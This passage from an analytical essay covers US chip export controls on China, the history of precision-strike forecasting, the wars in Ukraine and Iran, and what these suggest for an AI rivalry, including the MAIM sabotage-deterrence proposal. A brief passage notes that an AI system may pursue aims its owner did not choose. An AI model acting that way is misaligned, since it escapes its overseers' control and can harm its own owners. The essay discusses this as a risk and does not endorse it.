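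DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, gives a rough idea of what the limit might do. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips 57 days, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer just under the limit, with a data centre of 750 similar chips, could repeat that run in about five months, but a run ten times larger would take more than four years. The rule would therefore greatly hinder a company that wanted to train a much larger model abroad, while doing little to stop those content with models of V3's size. It would be less effective if a company could spread a run across data centres that regulators don't recognise as linked.

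Efficient training methods help American companies too, since they can apply the same methods to more chips. DeepSeek's model is the example usually cited to show that efficient training defeats the export controls. The company estimated that renting the chips for the training run would have cost about $5.6 million, far less than most people expected for such a capable model, but that figure excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek also trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls and which Washington restricted in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips.

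Chinese chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the U.S. official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. By outside estimates, its 384-chip CloudMatrix system, from 2025, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent and used about four times the electricity. The extra electricity use is a real burden, but China has abundant electricity. A strategist who wanted to raise China's costs would look for a response that used up something scarce there, such as experienced chip engineers or the machines that make advanced chips.

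#### Costs, time and substitution

Calculating a burden ratio for the controls starts with the American loss. Nvidia expected the ban on its H20 chip to cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025. At that rate, the annual loss would be $32 billion, or about 0.1 percent of the American economy. An equal share of China's economy is roughly 150 billion yuan, so the ratio exceeds 1 to 1 only if the controls cost China more than that each year. Lost sales overstate the American cost, because Nvidia would have spent part of the money on making the chips and can sell some of its output elsewhere.

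The Chinese side is much harder to estimate. In 2024 Beijing set up a state fund for the chip industry with 344 billion yuan to invest over many years. It had set up similar funds in 2014 and 2019, before the broad controls existed, so it would probably have spent much of this money anyway. The controls also hurt China in ways that don't appear in any budget, such as smugglers' markups, delayed models and the months engineers spend adapting software to Huawei's chips. The ratio may be above 1, but the public figures don't establish that.

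Soviet missile sites had no civilian use and became obsolete when the bombers changed, whereas Chinese chip factories built in response to the controls earn money, train engineers and make the next American embargo less effective. The controls could therefore be a bad bargain for the United States even at a high burden ratio, if the spending gives China an industry it would otherwise have lacked.

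Critics can make a strong case that the controls helped Huawei. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and the software written for them, to anything made in China. The embargo gave those companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and no state fund could have done that so quickly. Smuggling and renting chips also weaken the embargo. Beijing can impose costs too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported in November 2026 that China had threatened countermeasures, and that its suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with many industrial and military uses, would expire that month. If these measures took effect, an accurate cost ratio would have to include American companies' losses from them.

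The best argument for the controls is that they delay China. China was already trying to replace foreign chips, so the controls only sped up an existing policy. In the meantime, Chinese laboratories have less computing power for experiments, training and serving customers, which matters more the faster models improve. If the next few years are decisive, a delay of two or three years could be worth a great deal even if China has an excellent chip industry by 2035. The smuggling also supports this argument, since companies would not pay a premium for illegal Nvidia chips if Chinese ones were an adequate replacement.

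Judging by evidence from 2025 and 2026, the controls have probably delayed China somewhat and have also sped up its shift to substitutes. The argument that they can exhaust China is weak, because the sums are small relative to its economy. Their value depends mostly on how the United States uses the extra time, and on whether the controls stay tight while the delay matters. Sabotage is a more direct way to cause delay. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April* relays an October 2026 Politico report that the Pentagon has set up a secret office to develop ways of disrupting foreign weapons technology. A Pentagon spokesman called this "simply not true".

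American chip policy has not followed a single strategy. In late 2026 the government still allowed sales of the H200 to China, although Nvidia said it had stopped them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested allowing sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. Officials who want China to depend on American technology need Chinese companies to keep buying it, while those who want to slow Chinese AI need to limit China's access to chips. Selling older chips on a fixed delay could partly serve both goals if Chinese companies could count on the supply. After the reversals of 2025, however, they have good reason to buy what they can now and design their future systems around Huawei.

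## Precision weapons: forecasting what happens when both sides have them

In the late 1970s Soviet military theorists began to write that accurate conventional weapons would transform war, and Marshall's office read their work. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall recalled that the United States was laying the groundwork for the change while Soviet rather than American theorists thought about its consequences. His office concluded that further American investment would deepen Soviet anxiety, which was itself a competitive strategy. Marshall also wanted to know whether the theorists were right, and his office's answer became its best-known forecast.

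### The reconnaissance-strike complex

Soviet writers called the new system a reconnaissance-strike complex. It links wide-area sensors to accurate munitions through automated command, which passes a target from sensor to weapon almost at once. Part of their alarm came from Assault Breaker, an American programme that started in 1978. An airborne radar was to find tank columns far behind the front, and missiles would release guided submunitions over them within minutes. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the idea could work.

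*The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) explains that this threatened the value of a decade of Soviet military spending. Moscow had invested heavily in tanks and aircraft since the late 1960s, and by the late 1970s its commanders thought the danger of a NATO attack had fallen sharply. Now Soviet authors expected weapons that could strike ten times deeper than armies had in the Second World War and hit with 60 to 90 percent of their shots. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, wrote that new conventional weapons would be at least ten times as destructive as existing ones, bringing them closer to weapons of mass destruction. A Pentagon study had similarly proposed in 1975 that conventional weapons that almost never missed could replace nuclear ones in many situations.

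### The 1992 assessment

In December 1990 Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an army officer in his office, to put aside his work on the military balance in Europe and study the change the Soviet theorists had described. The Gulf War of 1991 was the first large trial of the new weapons. F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 percent of the sorties in the air campaign but struck 40 percent of the strategic targets.

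Krepinevich, whose paper circulated in the Pentagon in July 1992, thought the revolution had barely begun. He compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, when the British first used tanks in large numbers. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems, they were poor at judging what their bombs had destroyed, and Iraq had neglected many simple ways of disrupting their attacks. Aircrews also had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when one had just fired nearby.

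He defined a military-technical revolution by four elements that must combine: new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of fighting, and organisations suited to them. Much of his evidence came from the years between the world wars. Marshall had long used the example of May 1940, when France had the same kinds of equipment as Germany but planned to fight as it had in the First World War, only more efficiently. British writers had described fast armoured warfare before the Germans practised it, but the British army never reorganised to fight that way. Britain also put its carrier aircraft under the Royal Air Force, and its naval aviation fell behind. American naval officers judged a carrier by how many aircraft it could launch, which served them well in the Pacific.

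Krepinevich expected the change to take another ten or twenty years, perhaps longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the office's hypothesis that it would take twenty to fifty. Krepinevich thought war would become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", because an enemy could probably destroy anything it could see and track. Tanks, manned aircraft, large warships and large satellites would therefore matter less, though he saw no need to scrap them while the United States had no military equal.

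He thought the cost of sensors, satellites and networks would keep most states from competing fully. But he also described a poorer opponent that might be the most formidable threat of the next twenty years. This "streetfighter" state would have ballistic and cruise missiles, perhaps a radical theocratic leadership, and a willingness to absorb great punishment. It would try to deny American forces the use of the air and the sea without trying to control either itself.

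The paper was unusual for Marshall's office because it used hardly any secret information and did not compare two armed forces. Many panels of experts discussed the questions because Marshall wanted them to develop a shared vocabulary. Agreement among people an office invited is fairly weak evidence that a forecast is right, though the historical cases strengthen the argument.

### When the monopoly ends

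Most of the 1992 paper is about what a leading power could do with precision weapons. Watts and Krepinevich later worked out what would happen in a mature precision-strike regime, in which all the main rivals have accurate long-range weapons and the sensors and communications to aim them.

Accurate weapons spread because guidance becomes cheap. Watts reported in 2013 that the US Army was developing a satellite-guidance kit that would cost under $3,000 and screw into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. Half of all unguided 155-millimetre shells fired at a target 30 kilometres away land more than 260 metres from it. With the kit, half land within about 30 metres, which is inside the shell's lethal radius of 50 metres.

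Once both sides have precision weapons, ports, runways and fuel depots are in danger, because an attacker needs only their coordinates. Moving targets are much harder to hit. Watts considers a Chinese ballistic missile fired at an aircraft carrier 1,000 nautical miles away. The missile flies for about ten minutes, and in that time a carrier at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere within an area of 79 square nautical miles. The attacker therefore has to correct the missile's aim in flight. That takes satellites and a network that keeps working under attack, which few countries can build.

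Each side then pushes the other back. A navy that expects to lose ships near a hostile coast keeps them farther out, and an air force moves to more distant bases. Longer flights mean fewer sorties a day and more reliance on expensive long-range missiles. Watts thought parts of Asia and the Middle East could become "no-go" zones that even the United States would hesitate to enter. Krepinevich's *Maritime Warfare in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime* (2014) extends this to two rivals whose zones overlap. A no man's land at sea lies between them, and surface ships might cross it only in short dashes.

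In such a war, both sides would focus on hiding their own forces and finding the enemy's. China has dug about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels for its missile forces, according to its state television. Before risking their ships, both sides would try to blind each other by jamming, cyberattack or strikes on satellites. Krepinevich warns that a commander would struggle to tell whether this had worked, since an enemy could pretend to be blind in order to set an ambush.

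Both sides would also worry about magazine depth, meaning how many weapons they have ready to fire. A guided weapon's accuracy doesn't depend on its range, but longer-range weapons cost more. By Watts's figures, a guided bomb dropped fairly near its target cost about $27,000, and a long-range cruise missile nearly $1.5 million. Even the cheaper weapons can run short. By the ninth week of the Afghan campaign in 2001, American forces had used about half of their roughly 10,000 satellite-guided bomb kits. When long-range missiles are scarce, armour and damage control regain value because an enemy must use more missiles on each ship.

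In *The Future of Precision-Strike Warfare*, Maurer (2023) expects long wars when both sides have precision weapons. Each side would destroy the other's means of projecting power, and neither could win quickly. Watts raised the worse possibility that a country losing a conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons, as Russian doctrine already allowed.

### A salvo against one radar

A worked example shows how much the size of a stockpile matters. Suppose an attacker wants at least a 90 percent chance of hitting the radar that guides a battery of interceptors. Each missile costs $1 million and has a 70 percent chance of hitting if nothing stops it. The battery holds 48 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying a missile. These figures are illustrative. The interceptors cost $12.7 million each, the price that Dünya's *İran savaşın başından bu yana 20 ABD askeri tesisine derin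 hasar verdi*, a Turkish report on a BBC analysis, gives for THAAD, the American system against ballistic missiles.

With no defence, two missiles are enough. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, only 4 percent of the missiles get through (0.2 × 0.2), and each missile fired has a 2.8 percent chance of hitting the radar. But the battery runs out of interceptors after 24 missiles, so two more bring the attacker's overall chance of hitting the radar to about 95 percent.

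| Defence | Missiles needed | Interceptors fired | Attacker's cost | Cost of interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | $2 million | None |
| 48 interceptors, two per missile | 26 | 48 | $26 million | $610 million |
| 48 interceptors, one per missile | 16 | 16 | $16 million | $203 million |
| 96 interceptors, two per missile | 49 | 96 | $49 million | $1.2 billion |
| 48 interceptors, two per missile, radar at one of four sites | 104 | 48 | $104 million | $610 million |

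If the missiles' accuracy were 60 or 90 percent, the attacker would still need 25 or 26 of them against the standard defence. Doubling the interceptors costs the defender another $610 million, but overcoming them costs the attacker only another $23 million. Hiding the radar at one of four sites is much more cost-effective, because the attacker doesn't know which site holds it and has to fire 26 missiles at each. The defender can calculate where a ballistic missile will land and ignore those heading for empty ground.

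The table makes defence look worse than it is. Whatever the interceptors protect may be worth far more than they cost, and the defender can bomb the launchers before they fire. But prices understate the problem in a short war, because the defender cannot buy interceptors that do not exist yet, whatever its budget.

### The Third Offset

In 2014 the Pentagon accepted much of this diagnosis. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort that officials later called the Third Offset, and his deputy, Robert Work, led it. An offset is a technical advantage that makes up for a rival's numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. China and Russia were now building their own precision networks, so Work looked for a new advantage in autonomous systems, artificial intelligence, and closer cooperation between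 people and machines.

The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the Third Offset over five years. The name fell out of use after the administration changed in 2017, though much of the research continued. Watts had complained in 2013 that the armed services were adding precision weapons to their existing organisations and ways of fighting. The Third Offset did little to change that, and the services went on buying short-range fighters and large carriers.

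### Three wars

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh. It attacked air defences, tanks and artillery with Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Oryx, a website that catalogues photographed losses, counted more than 200 lost Armenian tanks. Azerbaijan has about ten million people and had bought these weapons abroad, so they were easier to acquire than Krepinevich had expected. But the Armenians had nothing comparable, which made the war more like Germany's campaign of 1940 than a war in a mature regime. Azerbaijani infantry still had to take the key town of Shusha in close fighting.

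The war in Ukraine is a better test, because both sides could find and strike each other. When American HIMARS rocket launchers arrived in June 2022, Ukrainian crews used them to destroy ammunition depots well behind the front, and the Russian army moved its depots back and split them up. Ukraine was the weaker power and had hardly any warships, yet it created a no-go zone of the kind Watts described. It sank the cruiser *Moskva* with two missiles in April 2022, and by late 2023 Russia had moved many of its best ships out of Sevastopol.

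Countermeasures appeared quickly. Russian jamming disrupted the satellite guidance of Excalibur, an American artillery shell. In 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing a confidential Ukrainian assessment, that the shell's success rate had fallen below 10 percent before Ukraine stopped using it. Small explosive drones, many costing a few hundred dollars, took over many of the precision strikes. Ukrainian officials said Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024.

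Soviet theorists anticipated something like this too. According to *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), they used a separate term, reconnaissance-fire complex, for precision strike with short-range weapons such as artillery. In Ukraine both armies built such a complex, largely from commercial parts. These systems made movement near the front extremely dangerous, but neither side won quickly, and both kept firing thousands of unguided shells a day.

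The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 came closest to the contest with a streetfighter state. Iran attacked the sensors early. Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026), in *Radar bases housing key US missile interceptor hit in Jordan and UAE*, reported from satellite images that on 1 or 2 March Iran apparently destroyed the radar of an American THAAD battery in Jordan, more than 500 miles from Iran. The radar costs almost half a billion dollars, and the United States has only eight THAAD batteries. Two craters beside the radar suggest that Iran needed several attempts. Crews can move the radar on trailers, but it had been at the same base since at least mid-February.

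Mail.ru's *ABC News*, a summary of the American broadcaster's coverage, reports that at least ten radar sites were hit, including a large early-warning radar in Qatar. The extent of the damage is less certain. Dünya reports that a BBC analysis found three THAAD batteries out of action, two of them in the United Arab Emirates. Bordeaux and Mezzofiore could not tell whether the Emirati sites held radars at the time, or whether the batteries there were American. They also report that experts say a battery can still work without its own radar, though less well.

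Iran then attacked aircraft and buildings. An Associated Press investigation, published by Ynet as *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), counted more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites and billions of dollars in losses. The U.S. military had by then moved aircraft and other equipment out of the Persian Gulf. Dünya reported that at least 42 American aircraft were destroyed or damaged, including 24 Reaper drones. Watts had warned of this danger to American bases, but he had pictured Iran making the whole area too risky for American forces. Instead, they stayed close enough to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran, by the Pentagon's count.

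Iran combined scarce weapons with plentiful ones. Avaz's *Uništeni THAAD radari*, a Bosnian report, says Iran fired 1,072 drones and 196 ballistic missiles at the Emirates in the first days, more than five drones per missile. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the BBC that the opening salvos were meant to overwhelm air defences by numbers, and that within days Iran had switched to smaller, more precise attacks. The number of missiles fired at the Emirates also fell sharply, perhaps because Iran was saving them or had lost launchers. The count alone can't show which.

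Interceptor stocks were a concern before this war. CNN reported that in June 2025, during twelve days of fighting between Israel and Iran, American crews fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of the American stock. Lockheed Martin could then make 96 a year. In January 2026 it agreed to raise that to 400 a year over seven years, but the war began the next month.

### What the forecasters missed, and the sceptics

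The forecasters correctly predicted the spread of accurate weapons and the danger to large, fixed bases, but they only partly foresaw cheap drones in enormous numbers. Krepinevich expected unmanned aircraft to take over much of the work of pilots, and the 1975 Pentagon study had considered a drone that would crash into an oil refinery at the end of its mission. But he and Watts assumed that effective strike networks would remain expensive. Watts noted that the US Air Force had declined to produce a small missile that searched for its own targets, partly because commanders would lose control over it. Ukrainian and Russian engineers, working under the pressure of war with parts from the consumer market, were less reluctant to build such weapons.

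The change was also slower than many people in the 1990s expected. In 2013 Watts found that the United States still had a virtual monopoly on long-range precision strike. Other countries had less need for it or less money, and connecting sensors to weapons in real time had proved extraordinarily hard. Krepinevich's estimate of "ten to twenty years, or longer" is hard to prove wrong, because "or longer" allows almost any date. The estimate of twenty to fifty years has held up better than the shorter one.

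The forecasts were most wrong about attrition. In 1992 Krepinevich thought that forces might strike an enemy's most vital functions at the outset, without first defeating its army. That assumed one side would know much more than the other. In Ukraine both sides could see a great deal and replace their losses. In Iran the United States did have a large advantage, yet thousands of strikes did not stop Iranian attacks, which the Associated Press counted through August.

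Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist and probably the best-known sceptic, argues that success in battle since about 1918 has depended on how well troops use cover, disperse, and coordinate infantry, armour and artillery. Better weapons have much more effect on armies that do this badly than on those that do it well. At the battle of Shah-i-Kot in Afghanistan in 2002, American forces had watched a small valley intensively but found fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before ground troops ran into them. In 2023 Biddle argued that tank losses in Ukraine were within the range seen in the world wars. Historians add that most military changes are gradual. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that hunters used rifles for more than a century before armies replaced the musket.

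Biddle's argument is strong on land, where soldiers can dig in and hide in woods and towns. It is weaker for airfields, large radars and surface ships, which are hard to hide, and most of the clearest successes of precision weapons have been against those targets. Krepinevich had himself written that forces trying to hide would respond to those trying to find them. But Biddle thinks precision weapons make old mistakes more damaging, whereas Krepinevich expected them to make whole kinds of forces less useful. Tanks don't fit either view well, since drones drove them back from the front line in Ukraine but neither army gave them up.

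None of these wars was between two rich powers with full long-range networks. The case that Watts and Krepinevich studied most closely, a naval war between the United States and China in the western Pacific, has not happened.

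## What the precision-weapons case suggests for two rivals with advanced AI

Two rivals with mature precision weapons would probably also have advanced AI, and some strategists expect AI to upset the balance again. In *The Origins of Victory*, his 2023 book on military innovation, Krepinevich argues that the United States has lost the near monopoly on precision warfare it held for several decades. He thinks AI, synthetic biology, quantum computing and other technologies will bring another revolution, and that armed forces must race to exploit it or put their countries in great danger. According to Rocky Mountain Navy's blog review, *A disruptive path to victory in The Origins of Victory* (2024), he almost certainly finished the text in late 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

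The precision-weapons case had five stages: an American monopoly, spread to rivals, a search for countermeasures, new ways of fighting and organising, and rivalry between sides with similar weapons. Krepinevich and several other authors compare parts of this history with AI, but none seems to cover all five stages. The comparison of countermeasures and much of what follows about rivalry between equals are therefore inference.

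### From monopoly to rivalry

The obstacles that preserved the American monopoly on long-range precision strike for more than twenty years after the Gulf War hardly apply to AI. China wants AI, can pay for it, and has companies that already build it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) puts China only about six months behind the United States. The United States comes closest to a monopoly in advanced chips, and even there it depends on foreign suppliers.

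The atomic bomb may be a better guide to how long such a lead lasts. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, calls America's decisive nuclear advantage "very short-lived", yet he wants the United States to extend its AI lead over China as far as it can. He sees little prospect of cooperation with Beijing and fears that closely matched rivals would lower each other's ethical standards. However desirable a lead may be for those reasons, the nuclear history gives little reason to expect it to last.

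AI is also spreading faster than precision weapons did. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Guided weapons also became cheaper, but it happened over decades.

Armies answered precision weapons with jamming, decoys and tunnels, and some countermeasures to AI would work similarly. Owen Daniels of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted before the latest generation of models that military AI could fail outside the conditions it was trained for and was vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. An enemy could therefore disguise its equipment in ways the training data didn't include. The contest has already begun in Ukraine, where jamming gave engineers a reason to put AI on drones so that they could finish an attack without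 a radio link. Other countermeasures would target the development of AI, through export controls, theft or sabotage. These have no close parallel in the precision case, since the Soviet Union could do little to stop American engineers working on Assault Breaker.

Daniels also drew the most direct comparison of the fourth stage. He applied the four elements of the 1992 assessment to American and Chinese military AI, and found rapid but uneven progress in the technology, some new systems, and little change in how either army fought. Neither country had reorganised its forces because of AI. In a longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels concluded that in the near term AI was more likely to complete the revolution in precision strike than to start a new one. Both works are now dated. Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, mainly because of cheap drones and to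 a lesser extent because of AI.

Daniels's historical example is the aircraft carrier. The American and Japanese navies both had modern carriers, and he credits the American advantage to better ways of using them. But Japan massed six carriers against Pearl Harbor in 1941, before the US Navy operated that way, and American shipyards then built far more carriers than Japan could. The case supports his point that owning a technology isn't enough, but it also shows that a navy with good ideas about using a weapon can lose to one that has many more of them.

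Force size may matter even more once both sides have AI. MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* introduces a RAND study of four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes one of the study's scenarios, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller force of better ones. AI makes such a force possible because the drones don't need 950 trained pilots.

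Lanchester's equations, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, explain the result. For 300 drones to match 950 cheap ones, each must be about ten times as effective, because 950 divided by 300 is 3.17, and the square of that is about 10. If the better drones were three times the price, the two forces would cost roughly the same, so the buyer would need ten times the effectiveness for three times the money. However, the equations assume that every drone can reach every enemy. A better drone with a longer range could destroy many of the cheap ones before they fired.

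Cost per unit matters for AI models too. An army that wanted a model to examine every satellite image would care about the cost of examining each one. Its chips and electricity would limit how many copies of the model it could run, much as magazine depth limits a missile force. A slightly worse model that cost a tenth as much to run could be the better choice for most of this work.

### Data centres as targets

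Mature precision weapons are most dangerous to large, fixed targets, and AI depends on some of the largest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot for companies to put underground easily. Anyone with satellite images can locate these data centres.

A data centre is a less decisive target than a radar, though. An attack would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, but the owner could restart any model it had saved elsewhere. If the same chips were spread over four sites, an attacker would have to strike all four to destroy them. Companies serving customers can spread their chips more easily than those training one very large model, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. Webster expects the United States to need smaller data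 centres near users if the main work is running models. A country therefore has more to lose from an attack on a few buildings when its advantage depends more on training the next model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The precision revolution may be a poor standard for judging AI. In the London Review of Books, a sceptical reviewer of *The Origins of Victory* calls Krepinevich's 1992 paper celebratory and complains that the armed forces and their suppliers accepted without challenge the link between stealth, precision and the victory over Iraq. AI companies, like those suppliers, stand to gain from the belief that their product decides wars.

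The clearest difference from precision weapons is that AI models are easy to copy. A country that steals the design of a missile still has to build every missile. DeepSeek's V3 model consists of 671 billion numbers, most of which take up one byte each, so a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about an hour and a half. V3 is free to download, but a secret model of the same size would take about as long to copy. The thief would still need chips to run it, and a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies. Theft could therefore remove a rival's lead in model quality overnight without reducing its lead in the number of copies it can run.

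Unlike missiles, AI models already help engineers build their successors. If that help became large enough, a lead in AI might grow with time, whereas the lead in precision weapons shrank. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace suggests that AI is speeding up development to some extent, but it doesn't show that the leader's advantage is growing, because competitors can use AI in the same way.

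Private firms also have far more control over AI than they had over precision weapons. The Pentagon paid for Assault Breaker and decided who could have it. Webster puts American private investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the $3.3 billion in federal spending on AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies sell the same models to armies, banks and schoolchildren. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this makes arms control very difficult. Military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economy as well as its armed forces. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different, for instance with special hardware or watermarks.

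Finally, an AI system, unlike a missile, can pursue aims its owner did not choose. Drexel compares the danger to NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and harmed Russia itself. A better precision weapon nearly always helped the side that owned it, but a more capable AI system could leave its owner worse off.

### Could one side win for good?

Hendrycks and Khoja think a short lead could become permanent. They use "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. A state that began this process could leap ahead to superintelligence, then develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. Webster calls people who expect something like this "sprinters", and counts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among them. He argues that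 if they are right, the United States should put AI ahead of every other long-term defence investment, perhaps giving up its next fighter and submarine. If it does so and they are wrong, it will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industry.

A lasting victory would probably require all of these:

- AI research speeds up sharply once AI does it, and a shortage of compute doesn't hold it back.
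- The rival fails to start its own recursion during the months it is behind.
- The rival can't steal the model or the method.
- The leader turns its research into working weapons, in sufficient numbers, before the rival reacts.
- The weapons can defeat a nuclear deterrent.

If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. They aren't independent, since an AI that sped up research could also help to guard secrets and run factories, so the combined chance would be higher. The 70 percent is invented, but the calculation shows that someone can find every step likely and still think all five together unlikely, though even a 17 percent chance would be far too high to ignore.

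James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the last condition. He argues that even with AGI, a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power won't be reliable. The attacker can't rehearse the real operation, while the defender can use decoys, move forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks and keep other means of delivery. If the defender has 50 nuclear missiles and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. Even at 99 percent per missile, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one survives.

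This arithmetic treats each missile as a separate target. An attack that disabled the command system could stop all of them at once, a danger that Jim Mitre of RAND raised in his testimony to the US Senate. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* includes among its five a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding flaws in computer defences that it permits a "splendid first cyber strike". Whether the last condition can hold therefore depends largely on how much of a nuclear force shares a single weakness. Governments keep this secret and may not know it themselves.

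Other experts expect no such moment. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the future of warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, questions the assumptions that AGI either exists or doesn't and that its arrival would cause a sudden jump. Capabilities might keep growing while armies adopt them. Webster says most experts in both countries are "marathoners", who expect AI to improve one industry after another and think adoption will decide the competition.

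The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the historical case for this view. He argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many ordinary engineers, who spread new methods of using machinery across industries, and not because of any single American invention. By this reasoning, China's AI Plus targets are a sounder plan than a race to AGI. But electricity and machine tools needed new factories, while a company can add AI to software it already uses, so the slow spread of earlier technologies is only a rough guide to how fast AI will spread.

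RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead afterwards if it had even a modest advantage in resilience and risk management. They expect this advantage to matter more if AI causes serious accidents that spread through infrastructure and supply chains.

The marathoners seem right about most economic and military uses, but their view doesn't rule out a sudden cyber weapon. Governments may also act on the belief that a permanent advantage is possible, whether or not it is. Mitre told the senators that perceptions of a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players who thought the advantage would be large and lasting were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China.

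### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into dominance or risked losing control of a superintelligence. Rivals would threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and the paper called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

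The threatened attacks could escalate from covertly sabotaging a training run to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to attacking targets unrelated to AI. To keep this stable, the three want states to tell each other what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

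*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea as precedents. These cases offer limited encouragement, because Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea went on to build an arsenal.

#### Can each side see the other?

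The proposal assumes that each state can tell how far its rival has progressed, which Jason Ross Arnold doubts in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to observe, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or it might miss a new method altogether. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, so Chinese spies would have many places to watch. Each state would also find it hard to tell whether its rival was spying to monitor a project or to copy it.

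Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, which would improve visibility. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that this reasoning is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to act when a rival reaches a certain point unless it can see the rival reach it, yet the threat is supposed to provide that visibility.

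A company that expects sabotage has more reason to hide its work, so the reply about the race, though fair, doesn't show that threats help. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could estimate only within a wide range how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

#### Where is the threshold?

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney object that progress towards this, unlike a missile launch, comes in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Others, including David Abecassis, a researcher cited in the reply, fear that a recursion, with AIs building better AIs, could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

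Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. But vague lines work better when both sides can agree on what has happened. Everyone would notice a national blackout, while the share of research that AI does inside a laboratory can rise from 60 to 90 percent without any outward sign.

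MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute. Outsiders could observe these more easily, but agreement would be harder because governments would have to give up many ordinary benefits of AI.

#### Would sabotage stop anything?

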